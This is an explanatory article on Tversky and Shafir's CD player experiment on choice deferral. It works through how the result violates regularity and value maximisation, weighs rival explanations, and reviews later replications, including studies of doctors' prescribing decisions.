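# Tversky and Shafir's CD player experiment: choosing neither when a second good option is added

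## The experiment and the principle it tested

The CD player experiment is a study of consumer choice by the psychologists Amos Tversky of Stanford and Eldar Shafir of Princeton. They asked people to imagine passing a shop on the day of a sale. When the shop had one bargain, a Sony CD player, 34% said they would wait instead of buying. When it also had a bargain on an Aiwa player, 46% said they would wait. Tversky and Shafir reported the result in *Choice under Conflict*, published in *Psychological Science* in 1992.

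The result is odd because much of economics assumes that people pick whatever they value most. If a shopper would rather buy the Sony than wait, adding an Aiwa gives them no obvious reason to wait. Tversky and Shafir proposed that people put off choices they find hard. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, have since cast doubt on whether the effect replicates.

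### The one-day sale

*The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Effect on Decision Making* (Roller, 2011) describes the scenario. Respondents imagined that they wanted a CD player but had not settled on a brand or model, and that they passed a shop holding a one-day sale, where a popular Sony cost $99, well below its list price. They could buy it or, in Roller's paraphrase, wait and do more research. Of those who read this version, 66% said they would buy the Sony and 34% said they would wait.

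Other respondents read the same story with a second player added, a more sophisticated Aiwa for $169, also well below list price. In this group, 27% chose the Sony, 27% chose the Aiwa and 46% chose to wait. In a third version, the second player was an inferior Aiwa, and only 24% chose to wait.

Because the sale lasts only one day, a shopper who waits may learn more about CD players but will probably pay more for the Sony later. This cost was imaginary, since nobody in the study spent any money.

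The *choice set* is all the options open to a person at one time, including waiting where that is possible. In the first version of the story it has two options, the Sony and waiting, and in the second it has three. *Deferral* means choosing none of the items now, in order to wait, search further or decide later.

### From value maximisation to regularity

*Value maximisation* is the principle that each option has a value that does not depend on the choice set, and that a person picks the option with the highest value. Tversky and Shafir considered this the core of classical decision theory and set out to test it. Its main consequence, as Simonson and Tversky (1992) explain, is that a consumer who prefers brand x to brand y when only those two are available cannot come to prefer y to x because brand z is added. The principle also covers deferral, by treating waiting as another option with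 its own value. Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, gives the classical rule that a person keeps searching if the expected value of the search is higher than the value of the best option already available.

A shopper can rank the Sony, the Aiwa and waiting from best to worst in six ways, if there are no ties. If the ranking stays the same whatever the shop offers, it determines what the shopper does in both versions of the story.

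| Ranking, best to worst | Choice with the Sony alone | Choice with both players |
|---|---|---|
| Sony, Aiwa, wait | Sony | Sony |
| Sony, wait, Aiwa | Sony | Sony |
| Aiwa, Sony, wait | Sony | Aiwa |
| Aiwa, wait, Sony | wait | Aiwa |
| wait, Sony, Aiwa | wait | wait |
| wait, Aiwa, Sony | wait | wait |

Shoppers who wait when both players are on sale rank waiting first, so they also wait when only the Sony is on sale. Adding the Aiwa switches shoppers from waiting to buying only if they rank the Aiwa first, waiting second and the Sony last. It can therefore lower the share who wait, but cannot raise it. This follows the principle of *regularity*, which says that adding an option to a choice set cannot raise the share of people who choose an option already in it.

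No mixture of the six types produces the reported percentages. People in the last three rows wait when only the Sony is on sale, so those rows must total 34%. People in the last two rows wait when both players are on sale, so those rows must total 46%. The first of the three rows, which ranks Aiwa first, waiting second and Sony third, would therefore have to contain minus 12% of the population.

The result that violates value maximisation is the 12-point rise in the share of people who chose to wait. The largest change was the fall in the Sony's share from 66% to 27%, which Roller presents as the thing that needs explaining, but that fall alone is consistent with the principle. A shopper who ranks the Aiwa first, the Sony second and waiting third buys the Sony when the Aiwa isn't offered and the Aiwa when it is. If all 39 points that the Sony lost had gone to the Aiwa, the results would have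 been consistent with the principle, but only 27 did and the other 12 went to waiting.

### Mixed tastes and separate groups

The argument holds whatever the mix of tastes among shoppers. Because no individual switches from buying to waiting when the Aiwa is added, the share of shoppers who wait cannot rise. The argument also holds if each shopper's ranking changes from day to day. In a *random utility model*, each choice follows a ranking of all options drawn from a distribution that is the same for every choice set. Each of the six rows of the table then has a probability, and the same subtraction gives the same impossible minus 12%.

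The derivation compares the same people in two situations, whereas the 34% and the 46% come from different people. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable because both should contain roughly the same mix of the six types, with a closer match in larger groups. A difference in waiting that is too big to be due to chance must then come from the choice set. Asking everyone both questions would avoid the sampling problem, but people who remember their first answer may try to be consistent with it.

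One widely used random utility model shows how far the result lies from what an economist would ordinarily expect. Gerasimou (2020), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, sets out the standard logit, in which every option has a fixed positive value and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total:

P(wait) = u(wait) / [u(wait) + u(Sony) + u(Aiwa)]

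When only the Sony is on sale, the formula has no Aiwa term. If the Sony's value is set at 1, a 34% rate of waiting puts the value of waiting at about 0.52. Equal shares of people chose each player when both were on sale, so the Aiwa's value is also 1. The predicted rate of waiting with both players is therefore 0.52 divided by 2.52, or about 20%. Tversky and Shafir found 46%. The logit makes stronger assumptions than regularity does, and other random utility models could predict any rate up to 34%, but none could predict a higher one.

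### When the new option carries news

Shafir applies regularity only when the added options bring no new information, because new information might give a shopper a good reason to change her ranking. A shopper who sees one player at a deep discount may think the offer is rare. If she sees two, she may conclude that such discounts are common and that she will find another next week. Or she may learn from the $169 Aiwa about features she had never considered, so that spending an afternoon reading reviews seems worthwhile. In both cases, her new beliefs make waiting more valuable to her, so she can choose to wait and still be maximising value.

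The CD player story is rather vulnerable to this worry because, in the story, respondents had not yet decided on a model and the option to wait was an option to find out more.

### The inferior Aiwa

One option *dominates* another when it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In the third version the Sony was plainly the better buy, so nobody should have ranked the Aiwa above it. This rules out the three rows of the table in which the Aiwa comes before the Sony. Of the remaining types, only people who rank waiting first, the Sony second and the Aiwa third would wait, and they would do so with or without the Aiwa. A value maximiser should therefore ignore the inferior player, and the share of people who waited should have stayed at 34%.

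The share of respondents who waited fell to 24%. That fall is compatible with regularity, but the purchases are harder to reconcile with it. The other 76% bought one of the two players, so unless at least 10% of respondents picked the worse one, the Sony's share must have risen above the 66% it had on its own, which regularity also rules out.

The second and third versions offered the same number of CD players, so that number alone cannot explain why 46% waited in the second and 24% in the third.

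### Gambles and pens

The same 1992 article reports studies with real stakes. In one, participants looked through a list of 12 gambles and were then offered two. They could choose one of the two, or first pay $1 to add a third gamble drawn at random from the list. They played the gamble they chose and kept the winnings, less any fee. Some participants were offered a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35, which meant trading better odds against a larger prize. The rest were offered the same 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14, which is clearly worse because the odds are the same and the prize is smaller. Participants paid for another gamble 64% of the time when the pair involved a trade-off, and 40% of the time when one gamble was clearly better.

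Value maximisation implies that any difference should go the other way, with people offered the $15 and $35 gambles less willing to pay a dollar for another gamble than people offered the $15 and $14 gambles. Both pairs include the $15 gamble, so replacing the $14 gamble with a 30% chance of $35 can only improve the best gamble available. The better that gamble is, the less likely a randomly added one is to beat it.

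The other study tested regularity directly. Eighty students filled in a questionnaire for $1.50. Afterwards, half could swap the money for a metal Zebra pen, and the other half could swap it for either the Zebra or a pair of plastic Pilot pens. The students saw the pens and were told that each prize normally cost just over $2. When only the Zebra was on offer, 25% kept the money, compared with 53% when both prizes were.

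The $1.50 is a *default*, what a person keeps or gets if they pick none of the offered items, and it differs from waiting. Gerasimou distinguishes an existing arrangement, such as a tenant's current lease, from the option of not choosing yet. A tenant can compare the lease with other flats on attributes such as rent and size, but putting off a choice has no such attributes, and an outside observer cannot tell what it is worth to the person. The students knew what $1.50 was worth and learned nothing new about it from seeing the Pilot pens, so the worry about information is much weaker for the pens than for the CD players.

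In *Decision Under Conflict* (1992), his final report to the Air Force office that funded the research, Tversky also mentions the article's finding that people given longer to finish a task finished it less often. He saw a parallel with the CD player experiment because extra time, like an extra option, can encourage people to put things off.

### How much a 12-point rise can bear

The logic of the CD player study is exact, but its percentages are estimates, and a rise of 12 points is not large for a survey. Roller gives the percentages without the number of respondents, so we can only calculate the precision by assuming a sample size. If 125 people had answered each of the two versions, the 95% interval for the rise (the range of true differences that fit the data by the usual standard) would run from about 0 to 24 points, so the study would barely show a violation, if it showed one at all.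 With 400 people per version, the interval would run from about 5 to 19 points, which would be fairly convincing evidence of a violation.

The group sizes are known for the pens, with 40 students in each group. The 28-point rise has a confidence interval of roughly 7 to 48 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be modest or very large.

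## Conflict and the rival explanations

Tversky and Shafir attribute the extra waiting to the good Aiwa making the decision harder. When only the Sony is on sale, the shopper just has to decide whether the bargain is worth taking. If the Aiwa is on sale too, she also has to decide whether the more sophisticated machine is worth another $70, and if she can't, waiting lets her avoid choosing.

### What makes a choice hard

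*Conflict* is the difficulty of choosing when each option is better than the other in some respect that matters. It depends on how the options' attributes compare, not on how much the options are worth overall. In an example that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, nobody hesitates between a trip to Rome and the same trip with a free drink, although the two are worth almost the same. Many people would hesitate between Paris and Rome, and adding a free drink to the Rome trip would not help them much. If they had valued the two trips equally, the drink should have settled the choice.

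Under value maximisation, this kind of difficulty should rarely arise. Shafir notes that either one option is worth much more than the other, which makes the decision easy, or the two are worth about the same, so it hardly matters which one a person picks.

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, proposed that people often look for reasons that resolve the conflict between options and justify their choice to themselves and to others. In the CD player story, the lower price is a reason to buy the Sony and the extra sophistication is a reason to buy the Aiwa. A shopper who finds neither reason decisive puts the choice off. If the Aiwa is an inferior model instead, she has a good reason to buy the Sony because it is plainly better.

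The search for reasons helps explain why fewer people waited when the Sony was on sale with the inferior Aiwa than when it was on sale by itself. Conflict alone would not predict this drop, because shoppers who saw only the Sony had no second player to weigh against it. The marketing researcher Ravi Dhar makes the same point in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997), arguing that an inferior option neither adds nor removes conflict.

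People can also escape a hard comparison without waiting. Shafir describes a 1995 study in which he and Donald Redelmeier asked neurologists and neurosurgeons which patient should have an artery operation first. When the candidates were a woman in her early fifties and a man in his seventies, 38% chose the man. When the list also included a second, very similar woman in her early fifties, 58% chose him. Putting one of the women ahead of the other is hard to justify, and a doctor can avoid doing so by picking the man.

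### The number of options

Two results count against the simpler explanation that people delay whenever they have more to look at. Adding the inferior Aiwa gave people more to look at but did not make them more likely to wait. In the gamble study, which had 224 participants, everyone saw two gambles, but people paid for another more often when the pair involved a trade-off.

The number of options may still matter when the list is long. Shafir cites an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who set up a tasting booth in an upscale grocery store. With 6 jams on the table, 40% of shoppers stopped and 30% of those bought a jam. With 24 jams, 60% stopped but only 3% of those bought one. The share of all passing shoppers who bought a jam fell from 12% to about 2%. But it is also harder to choose among 24 jams, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of options from the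 effect of a difficult choice.

### What a shopper can infer from a second bargain

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen gave an example with the same structure as the CD player result. A man would rather have tea at an acquaintance's house than go home, but if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, he goes home. Leaving has become more attractive because he has learned something about his host from the extra option. Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. We therefore can't conclude from the percentages who waited in the CD player study that anyone chose badly unless we also know what people inferred from the second player.

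Emir Kamenica's model in *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) describes how a sensible shopper could learn from what is on the shelf. Suppose she doesn't know which version of a product suits her and has to pick at random. A shop with room for only a few versions will stock the most popular ones, so a random pick has a fair chance of suiting her. As the shop adds less popular versions, her chances get worse and she has more reason to buy nothing. *Why We Like Middle Options, Small Menus*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the argument and endorses it as an explanation of much real shopping, arguing that choice sets usually contain information that people reasonably notice.

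This kind of inference could produce all three CD player results. A shopper who sees only the Sony may assume it suits most people. If she also sees a more sophisticated Aiwa, she has to work out what kind of buyer she is, or she may conclude that good deals are common. An inferior Aiwa raises neither problem, because she can rule it out at once and it isn't a second good deal. She may even conclude from it that the Sony is unusually good value, which would explain why fewer people waited.

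Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, tried to measure how much inference matters. They asked people where they thought the available products stood on a scale of price and quality, then calculated how far inference alone should shift their choices. For the products they used, inference accounted for two-thirds of the average effect of context. This result applies to context effects on choice in general, not to deferral in particular.

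The gamble study largely avoids the problem. Participants had already read the list that any extra gamble would come from, so seeing a 30% chance of $35 in their pair taught them nothing new about what else they might get.

Dhar applied the same idea to shopping. In his second study, 300 students first read about the same five products, all on sale at one or more branches of a local chain. They then learned which ones the first branch had, and could either buy there or go to another store. Some saw one good product, some saw two, and some saw a good one and an inferior one. An earlier study of his used similar choice sets but didn't first show everyone the same list. Each study covered four types of product, and the table gives the average share of people who chose nothing, calculated from his results.

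| Products on offer | CD players | Dhar, no shared list | Dhar, shared list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good product | 34% | 41% | 36% |
| Two good products | 46% | 52% | 47% |
| One good, one inferior | 24% | 28% | 18% |

The pattern stayed the same when everyone knew what else was on sale. The groups of students also gave similar answers when Dhar asked how likely they were to find a sale on their other trips. This is the best evidence that the extra deferral did not come from beliefs about other deals. The evidence is stronger for the four products together than for any single product, because most of the individual increases were significant only by a loose standard.

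### When waiting is worth the money

A shopper might also wait because she has more to gain from learning about the players. Suppose that, after allowing for price, she thinks the Aiwa is equally likely to be worth $40 more to her than the Sony or $40 less. If she buys now, she can expect to do equally well with either. If she researches them first, half the time she will find that the Aiwa is worth $40 more and buy it, and otherwise she will buy the Sony. The research gains her $20 on average, so she should do it if waiting costs her less than that.

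In general, if S and A are what the Sony and the Aiwa are worth to her and E stands for an average over what she thinks possible, the research is worth:

E[the larger of S and A] − the larger of E[S] and E[A]

Now suppose that the Aiwa is inferior, and she thinks it is worth between $20 and $100 less than the Sony. Nothing she could learn about the difference would make her buy the Aiwa, so she has no reason to research it. She should therefore be more willing to wait when the Aiwa is good than when it is inferior, which is what Tversky and Shafir found. The inferior-Aiwa version is strong evidence against the idea that more options always cause delay, but it isn't evidence against this explanation.

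The one-day sale is a problem for this explanation. Research helps only if the shopper can still buy the player she ends up preferring, and by then both will probably cost more. A shopper who loses a $30 discount to gain information worth $20 has made a mistake. The explanation also doesn't show why fewer shoppers wait when the shop adds an inferior player, unless that player changes their opinion of the Sony.

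The gambles are a better test because participants already knew the odds and prizes, so the $1 fee did not buy any information about the two gambles on offer. The average payoff was $9.75 for the 65% chance of $15, $10.50 for the 30% chance of $35 and $9.10 for the 65% chance of $14. The pair that made people search more therefore also included the gamble with the highest average payoff.

The explanation still fails if participants were unsure of their own taste for risk, because whatever that taste turned out to be, an extra gamble could not be worth more to those who faced the trade-off than to those who didn't.

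Tversky and Shafir found a similar effect with student apartments that differed in rent and distance from campus. This is weaker evidence against the explanation that people defer because waiting is useful, since Dhar describes the option to defer as a chance to wait and learn about the apartments. Someone who can't tell whether a lower rent makes up for a longer walk may have good reason to wait and learn more.

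Students in the pen study could not delay their choice, and nothing they learned later could improve the offer. The value of further search therefore can't explain why more of them kept the money when there were two prizes. The study also used real goods, so its result is harder to dismiss as only what people imagine they would do.

The pen study leaves other explanations open. No group saw the Zebra next to a plainly inferior prize, so the study can't separate the effect of conflict from the effect of the number of options. Some students may also have kept the money because a single Zebra looked like poor value next to a pair of Pilot pens, not because they found the decision hard. A general attachment to the money is less likely to explain the result, because it should have affected both groups.

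Varying time pressure is another way to separate the effect of conflict from the value of learning. If people wait to resolve their uncertainty, they should be more inclined to wait when they have had little time to think. *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports the opposite. Across five studies, time pressure reduced deferral when conflict was high and had no such effect when it was low. The paper's suggested explanation is that people in a hurry rely more on rules that avoid trade-offs, such as picking the product that does best on one important feature. People who don't weigh price against quality avoid the conflict that would have made them want to wait.

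In the study of extra time in *Choice under Conflict*, 60% of students returned a questionnaire when they had five days, 42% when they had three weeks and 25% when they had no deadline. This is only an analogy to the CD player experiment, because extra time adds no competing item or trade-off, and people given longer to do something may forget it.

### Unsure preferences

Dhar favoured a different explanation. He argued that people are often unsure what they prefer, and that they hesitate when two products seem about equally attractive because they might easily change their minds. On his account, hesitation depends on how close the products are in overall appeal, regardless of how many trade-offs they involve.

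He tested this with 190 students, who considered speakers, answering machines, laptops and electric shavers. When the shop had two good products that differed on two features, an average of 53% of students chose nothing, compared with 51% when the products differed on four, even though more trade-offs should mean more conflict. In another set of problems, adding a second product with only minor differences, such as a camera with a slightly different shutter speed and weight, still raised deferral by 11 percentage points.

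Dhar took this as evidence against conflict. But he acknowledged that conflict had no precise definition, and Tversky and Shafir's version doesn't require conflict to grow with every extra feature. Someone may find it just as hard to weigh one important advantage against another as to weigh two against two. The results do count against any theory in which each extra feature adds to the difficulty.

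In his third study, thirty students talked aloud while choosing, to show what they were thinking about. When the two products were equally attractive, 44% deferred, compared with 22% when one was clearly better. With equally attractive products, those who deferred made an average of 2.6 favourable comments about one product and 2.4 about the other, while those who bought made 2.6 about the product they chose and 1.4 about the one they rejected. This fits his explanation, although people may also find more good things to say about a product once they have settled on it.

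Dhar then kept the options the same and changed the task. He asked half of another 190 students to rate, before choosing, how much each feature made them want an option. On average, 55% of these students deferred, compared with 38% of the others. The students who rated the features also saw the two options as closer in appeal, but not as more similar in other ways. This suggests that closeness in appeal, rather than similarity in other ways, led more of them to defer.

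In another study, with 280 students, he let some people take both options. Deferral averaged 27% when they saw one option, 45% when they had to pick one of two and 23% when they could have both. He argued that people who were waiting for something better would not have stopped waiting just because they could take both. This is less convincing, because having both can be valuable in itself. For example, 66% chose both when the options were a film and dinner out on a Friday night.

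The most useful of Dhar's experiments gave people practice at making trade-offs. All 190 students saw a list of five products, and half then put a price on the features, such as how many extra dollars they would pay for an answering machine with one more outgoing message. All the students then chose between two products of about equal appeal or put off the choice. Practice cut deferral for answering machines from 32% to 16%, and the average across four products fell from 45% to 30%. When Dhar repeated the exercise with 160 other students and made one product clearly superior, the average fell by only 3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

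If practice had only helped people see that a product was good enough to buy, it should have reduced deferral in both experiments. It reduced deferral more when the choice was hard, as Dhar predicted. This comparison calls for some caution because fewer than a fifth of the students in the easy version deferred even without practice, so deferral had less room to fall.

Practice doesn't clearly separate unsure preferences from the other explanations, because they also predict that a student who has worked out what a feature is worth to her will wait less. She has less to gain from research, and she has resolved much of the conflict. Shafir says that choices create conflict partly because people don't know how to trade one attribute against another, which is very close to what Dhar means by uncertainty.

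The Rome example suggests how the two ideas fit together. Dhar uses a version of it, noting that nobody is undecided between Paris and Paris plus a dollar. Options can be very close in value without causing hesitation, as long as it is clear which is better. Trade-offs often make this unclear, but a shopper who knows exactly what the Aiwa's extra features are worth to her can still find the choice easy.

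## What happened when others repeated the studies

All the explanations so far assume that adding a good second option makes people more likely to wait. In the largest test of that assumption, Evangelidis and colleagues reanalyzed the published data and then ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. Some replications repeated an earlier study as closely as possible, and others tested the same idea with different materials. They concluded that their results "cast doubt on the replicability of prior research".

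The doubts come partly from Itamar Simonson, one of the three authors, who had helped develop the conflict explanation when he wrote *Reason-based choice* with Shafir and Tversky 30 years earlier.

### What the 40 replications compared

Like the CD player and pen studies, some of the earlier studies compared what people chose when there was a single option with what they chose when there were two options that involved a trade-off. This comparison tests regularity directly, because the larger choice set is the smaller one with an option added.

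Other studies compared choices between two options that each had an advantage with choices where one option was clearly worse, as when the second player was either the good Aiwa or the inferior one. This also tests whether people maximise value. If they do, nobody should pick the inferior Aiwa, so replacing it with a good one should never make more people wait.

Evangelidis and colleagues also re-examined a 1998 finding by Mary Frances Luce that people may defer more when trade-offs are hard than when they are easy. For example, many people would find it harder to accept a less safe car for a lower price than a less stylish one. More deferral over hard trade-offs would support the idea that conflict causes delay, but it wouldn't violate value maximisation, because the two groups see different cars and may like one set less.

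Small samples are unlikely to explain the disappointing results. The replications averaged 668 participants, and a study of that size, split evenly between two groups, has about a 90% chance of detecting a rise in waiting from 34% to 46%. It would usually miss a rise of two or three percentage points, so an effect that small could still exist. Even a tiny rise would violate regularity in principle, but it would be much harder to distinguish from the effects of what people infer from the second option.

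In discussing the older data, Evangelidis and colleagues cite several papers on p-curve, a method for judging whether a set of published results reflects a real effect. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Studies of a real effect produce many p-values close to zero. If there is no effect and journals publish only significant results, values just under 0.05 should be as common as very small ones. Dhar's individual results were mostly marginal, so they deserve this sort of check.

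A related prediction has also replicated poorly. In 2003, Dhar and Simonson proposed that letting people choose nothing draws them away from some options more than others, especially from compromises and options that are average in every respect. This would make sense if some people pick a compromise to avoid a hard choice, since choosing nothing also avoids it. In a forthcoming commentary, Evangelidis reports nine preregistered replications that supported only some of the 2003 hypotheses. In these studies, the option to choose nothing did not systematically draw people away from particular alternatives.

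Researchers may not be able to reliably increase deferral by changing the options in the ways that Tversky, Shafir, Dhar and Luce did, but hard decisions may still sometimes cause delay.

### One drug or two

The medical version of the experiment has had a similar history. For *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) mailed a survey to family doctors in Ontario, and 287 replied. The survey described a patient with chronic hip pain from osteoarthritis who was due to see a surgeon. According to the blogger afrakt in *JAMA Forum*, half of the doctors could either refer him without a new drug or refer him and start ibuprofen. The other half had a third option, to refer him and start piroxicam, another anti-inflammatory.

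When one drug was available, 47% of family doctors prescribed it, but when two were available, only 28% prescribed either. The doctors presumably already knew about both drugs, so it's harder to argue that the second one told them anything new, as a second bargain in a shop window might tell a shopper.

The published figures have been read in two ways. The abstract gives them as 53% and 72%, which most readers would take to mean that 72% of doctors prescribed when there was one drug and 53% when there were two. Stanford News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* reports them that way. The 47% and 28% figures come from *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025), which treats 53% and 72% as the shares who referred the patient without a drug. On either reading, the change is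 19 points and violates regularity.

Redelmeier and Shafir also asked members of Ontario's parliament about closing hospitals. Legislators given two candidates for closure were more likely to close neither than those given one were to keep it open. Only 41 legislators replied, about a third of those who received the survey, so this result adds little evidence. Redelmeier and Shafir called such biases "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions".

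The result was nevertheless influential. Collins (2025), in *More options, more action*, counted 622 citations. According to Altinger and colleagues, the practical lesson was that software suggesting treatments to doctors should keep the list short.

In *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, Roswarski and Murray (2006) gave the osteoarthritis problem to doctors affiliated with Indiana University's medical centre, and 192 replied. When there was one drug, 54.5% prescribed it, and when there were two, 56.0% prescribed one of them. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 16. That rules out a fall as large as in the original study, but not a smaller one.

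Roswarski and Murray found the original pattern only among doctors who didn't supervise medical students. In that group, 33% put off prescribing when there was one drug and 63% when there were two. Among supervisors, the share fell from 49% to 37%, though this difference could easily have been due to chance. Roswarski and Murray suggest that doctors learn how to handle such decisions from supervision and experience. This would fit Dhar's finding that practice at making trade-offs reduces deferral.

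This evidence is weak, though. A 30-point gap that is barely significant (p = 0.04) implies a group of only about 45 doctors. Roswarski and Murray also looked at experience, workload, fatigue and continuing education, and the more ways researchers divide a sample, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance.

### More drugs, more prescriptions

Altinger and colleagues found the opposite of the 1995 result. In May 2024 they gave 402 American primary care doctors two scenarios online. One was the hip problem, updated with current drug names and a new profession for the patient. In the other, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an on-screen alert suggested an anti-inflammatory instead. Doctors saw either one anti-inflammatory or several, drawn at random from a longer list.

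Across both scenarios, participants chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when only one was available and in 62.1% when there were more. In the hip scenario, the share of doctors who started a drug rose from 57.5% to 67.8%.

The table compares the three versions of the hip problem. The intervals are calculated from the published percentages, assuming equal group sizes in the first two studies.

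| Year published | Doctors | Prescribed, one drug offered | Prescribed, two drugs offered | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 287 | 47% | 28% | −19 (−30 to −8) |
| 2006 | 192 | 54.5% | 56.0% | +1.5 (−13 to +16) |
| 2025 | 402 | 57.5% | 67.8% | +10 (+1 to +20) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the first and last results. Either a difference in the doctors, their patients or the wording changed the effect, or at least one study had a flaw that the intervals don't reflect.

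The 2025 result is consistent with value maximisation. Under regularity, adding a drug can't raise the share of doctors who keep to the existing plan, and in the hip scenario that share fell from 42.5% to 32.2%. Adding a second drug also can't raise the share who choose the first. With two drugs available, 67.8% of doctors chose one of them, an average of about 34% for each, well below the 57.5% who chose the drug when only one was offered. A standard logit model with two equally good drugs would predict that 73% of doctors prescribe one of them, fairly close to the 67.8% who did.

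One simple reason for the rise is that a doctor who would rather keep the existing plan than prescribe the first drug may still prefer the second drug to the plan. If that were the whole explanation, more doctors should have prescribed a drug when a third and a fourth were added. In the back pain scenario, 30.5% chose an anti-inflammatory when there was one, 55.2% when there were two, 58.8% when there were three and 55.2% when there were four. Each of the last three groups had fewer than 70 doctors, so the study could have missed a modest further rise.

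Altinger and colleagues suggest that doctors may have sorted the options into anti-inflammatories and everything else, and taken a longer list of anti-inflammatories as a hint about what to prescribe. This seems especially plausible in the back pain scenario, where the alert was already steering them away from the opioid.

Careless answers could also have contributed. Someone who picks at random will choose a drug half the time when there is one and two-thirds of the time when there are two. That could account for part of the 10-point rise in the hip scenario. But even if every doctor had picked at random, adding a second drug would have raised the share choosing a drug by only about 17 points, less than the 25-point rise for back pain. The share would also have kept rising with three and four drugs. The trial also excluded 49 doctors who answered too quickly or failed attention checks.

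Women made up 58% of the doctors who saw one alternative and 41% of those who saw several. Random assignment would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials. There is no obvious reason why the gap would affect the choice of a painkiller, but it is a reason to repeat the trial.

### Were the drugs too alike?

A defender of the conflict explanation could say that the 2025 trial created no conflict, because Altinger and colleagues deliberately chose drugs with similar risks, benefits and dosing schedules. They also told doctors to assume that the costs were the same and that there was no single right answer. A doctor in the trial could therefore pick either drug without having to justify passing over the other.

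The objection is reasonable, and the original drugs did differ more. Patients usually take ibuprofen several times a day and piroxicam once, so a doctor had at least one practical difference to weigh.

But the Stanford press release describes Redelmeier and Shafir's drugs as "two similar medications", and in the artery surgery problem from their 1995 article, the patient they added was very similar to one already on the list. Roswarski, in *Human decision-making in medicine*, likewise describes the drugs in his replication as equally attractive. Redelmeier and Shafir didn't present their drugs as a difficult trade-off. They argued that doctors found it hard to decide between such similar options. If closely matched drugs don't create conflict, the 1995 result is a much less convincing example of it.

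The trial is a bigger problem for Dhar's explanation that people hesitate when options are close in overall appeal, because doctors didn't hesitate more when there were two evenly matched drugs.

### When one option is too few

The marketing researcher Daniel Mochon found that adding a second product can make people more willing to buy. In *Single-Option Aversion* (2013), he argues that people who see only one option want to look for others before they commit. He contrasts this with research on conflict, which found that extra options make people more likely to put off choosing.

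In one of his studies, some people saw a Sony DVD player, some saw a Philips and some saw both, according to a 2013 University of Chicago press release. Convertize's *Single-option Aversion definition* reports that 9% would buy the Sony when it was the only player, compared with 32% when the Philips was there too. Hoffeld, in *Single-Option Aversion*, reports that 66% would buy one of the players when both were shown, compared with about 10% when only one was.

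This also violates regularity, but the share that rose when it shouldn't have was the Sony's, not the share who bought nothing, as in the CD player result. The Sony's share more than tripled to 32% when it was no longer the only player. Under regularity, at least 32% should have bought it when it was. The share who bought nothing fell from about 90% to 34%, which regularity allows.

Mochon's other experiments suggest that the effect depends on people wanting to search, rather than on a second player reassuring them about the price or quality of the first. The effect could also last beyond the first set of options, since people who started with a single option were more likely to keep searching after they had seen others.

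Mochon's effect may help explain why fewer people waited in the CD player study when the shop added an inferior Aiwa, which gave them something to compare with the Sony. A good Aiwa would also have given them a comparison, but with a difficult trade-off. Whether more or fewer people waited would depend on which effect was stronger, and that could vary with the product, the price and the shopper. Mochon's shoppers were far more reluctant to buy a lone player than Tversky and Shafir's shoppers, two-thirds of whom took the Sony, perhaps because its one-day sale was a good enough reason to stop looking.

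If both effects are real, they could cancel out in a study that compares two good options with one, making it look as if conflict has no effect. This can't explain all the doubts about replication, because Evangelidis and colleagues also re-examined the comparison between a trade-off and dominance, in which both groups see two products.

The back pain results also loosely fit Mochon's effect, since the second drug made a large difference and the third and fourth made almost none. But the doctors who turned down the drugs were keeping to a treatment plan rather than searching for something better.

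### Are the materials out of date?

Few people today would want a CD player, even at a deep discount. If participants don't want either player, most will wait whether the shop offers one or two, and the trade-off between price and features won't make their decision hard. A direct replication could therefore fail even if Tversky and Shafir were right that conflict between options leads people to put off choosing.

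Shafir has made this argument about another of his experiments. In 1993 he described a custody case between a parent who was average in most respects and one with strong advantages and drawbacks, such as a very close relationship with the child and a lot of work travel. He asked some people which parent should get custody and others which should be denied it. The shares of people awarding and denying custody to the same parent should add up to 100%, but for the second parent they came to 119%. Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. Two later projects used the original wording and did not find the effect.

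Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, asked people to rate the parents' characteristics and found that some were now seen differently. Average working hours, which had seemed neutral in the original pilot test, now counted in a parent's favour. They then used the new ratings to choose characteristics for two new versions. In one, with 552 participants, 71% awarded custody to the parent with strong advantages and drawbacks and 57% denied it to the same parent, a total of 128%. In the other, the total was 119% again.

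The new studies, which Shafir and Cheek registered in advance, are good evidence that old materials can hide a real effect. But old materials don't always do so. Shafir's 1997 studies of the money illusion, the tendency to ignore inflation when thinking about money, gave similar results when repeated two decades later with their original wording, even though the sums of money were out of date.

For deferral, the argument is strongest in the CD player study. It is weaker for the pens, which have changed much less. It is also weaker for the 65% chance of $15, which is the same gamble as it was in 1992, although $15 buys less.

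The passage of time doesn't easily explain the different results for the medical version. Roswarski's 2001 dissertation reported no difference between one drug and two only six years after the original article. When Altinger and colleagues updated the hip scenario, the result moved further from the original. They note that doctors may now know more about the best care for hip osteoarthritis, so the medical background may have changed in ways that new drug names can't correct.

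The conceptual replications by Evangelidis and colleagues are a broader problem for the argument because they failed with different products, which outdated CD players can't explain. A defender would have to say that the new choices weren't hard either. That is possible, since a trade-off that looks difficult to a researcher may not feel difficult to a shopper.

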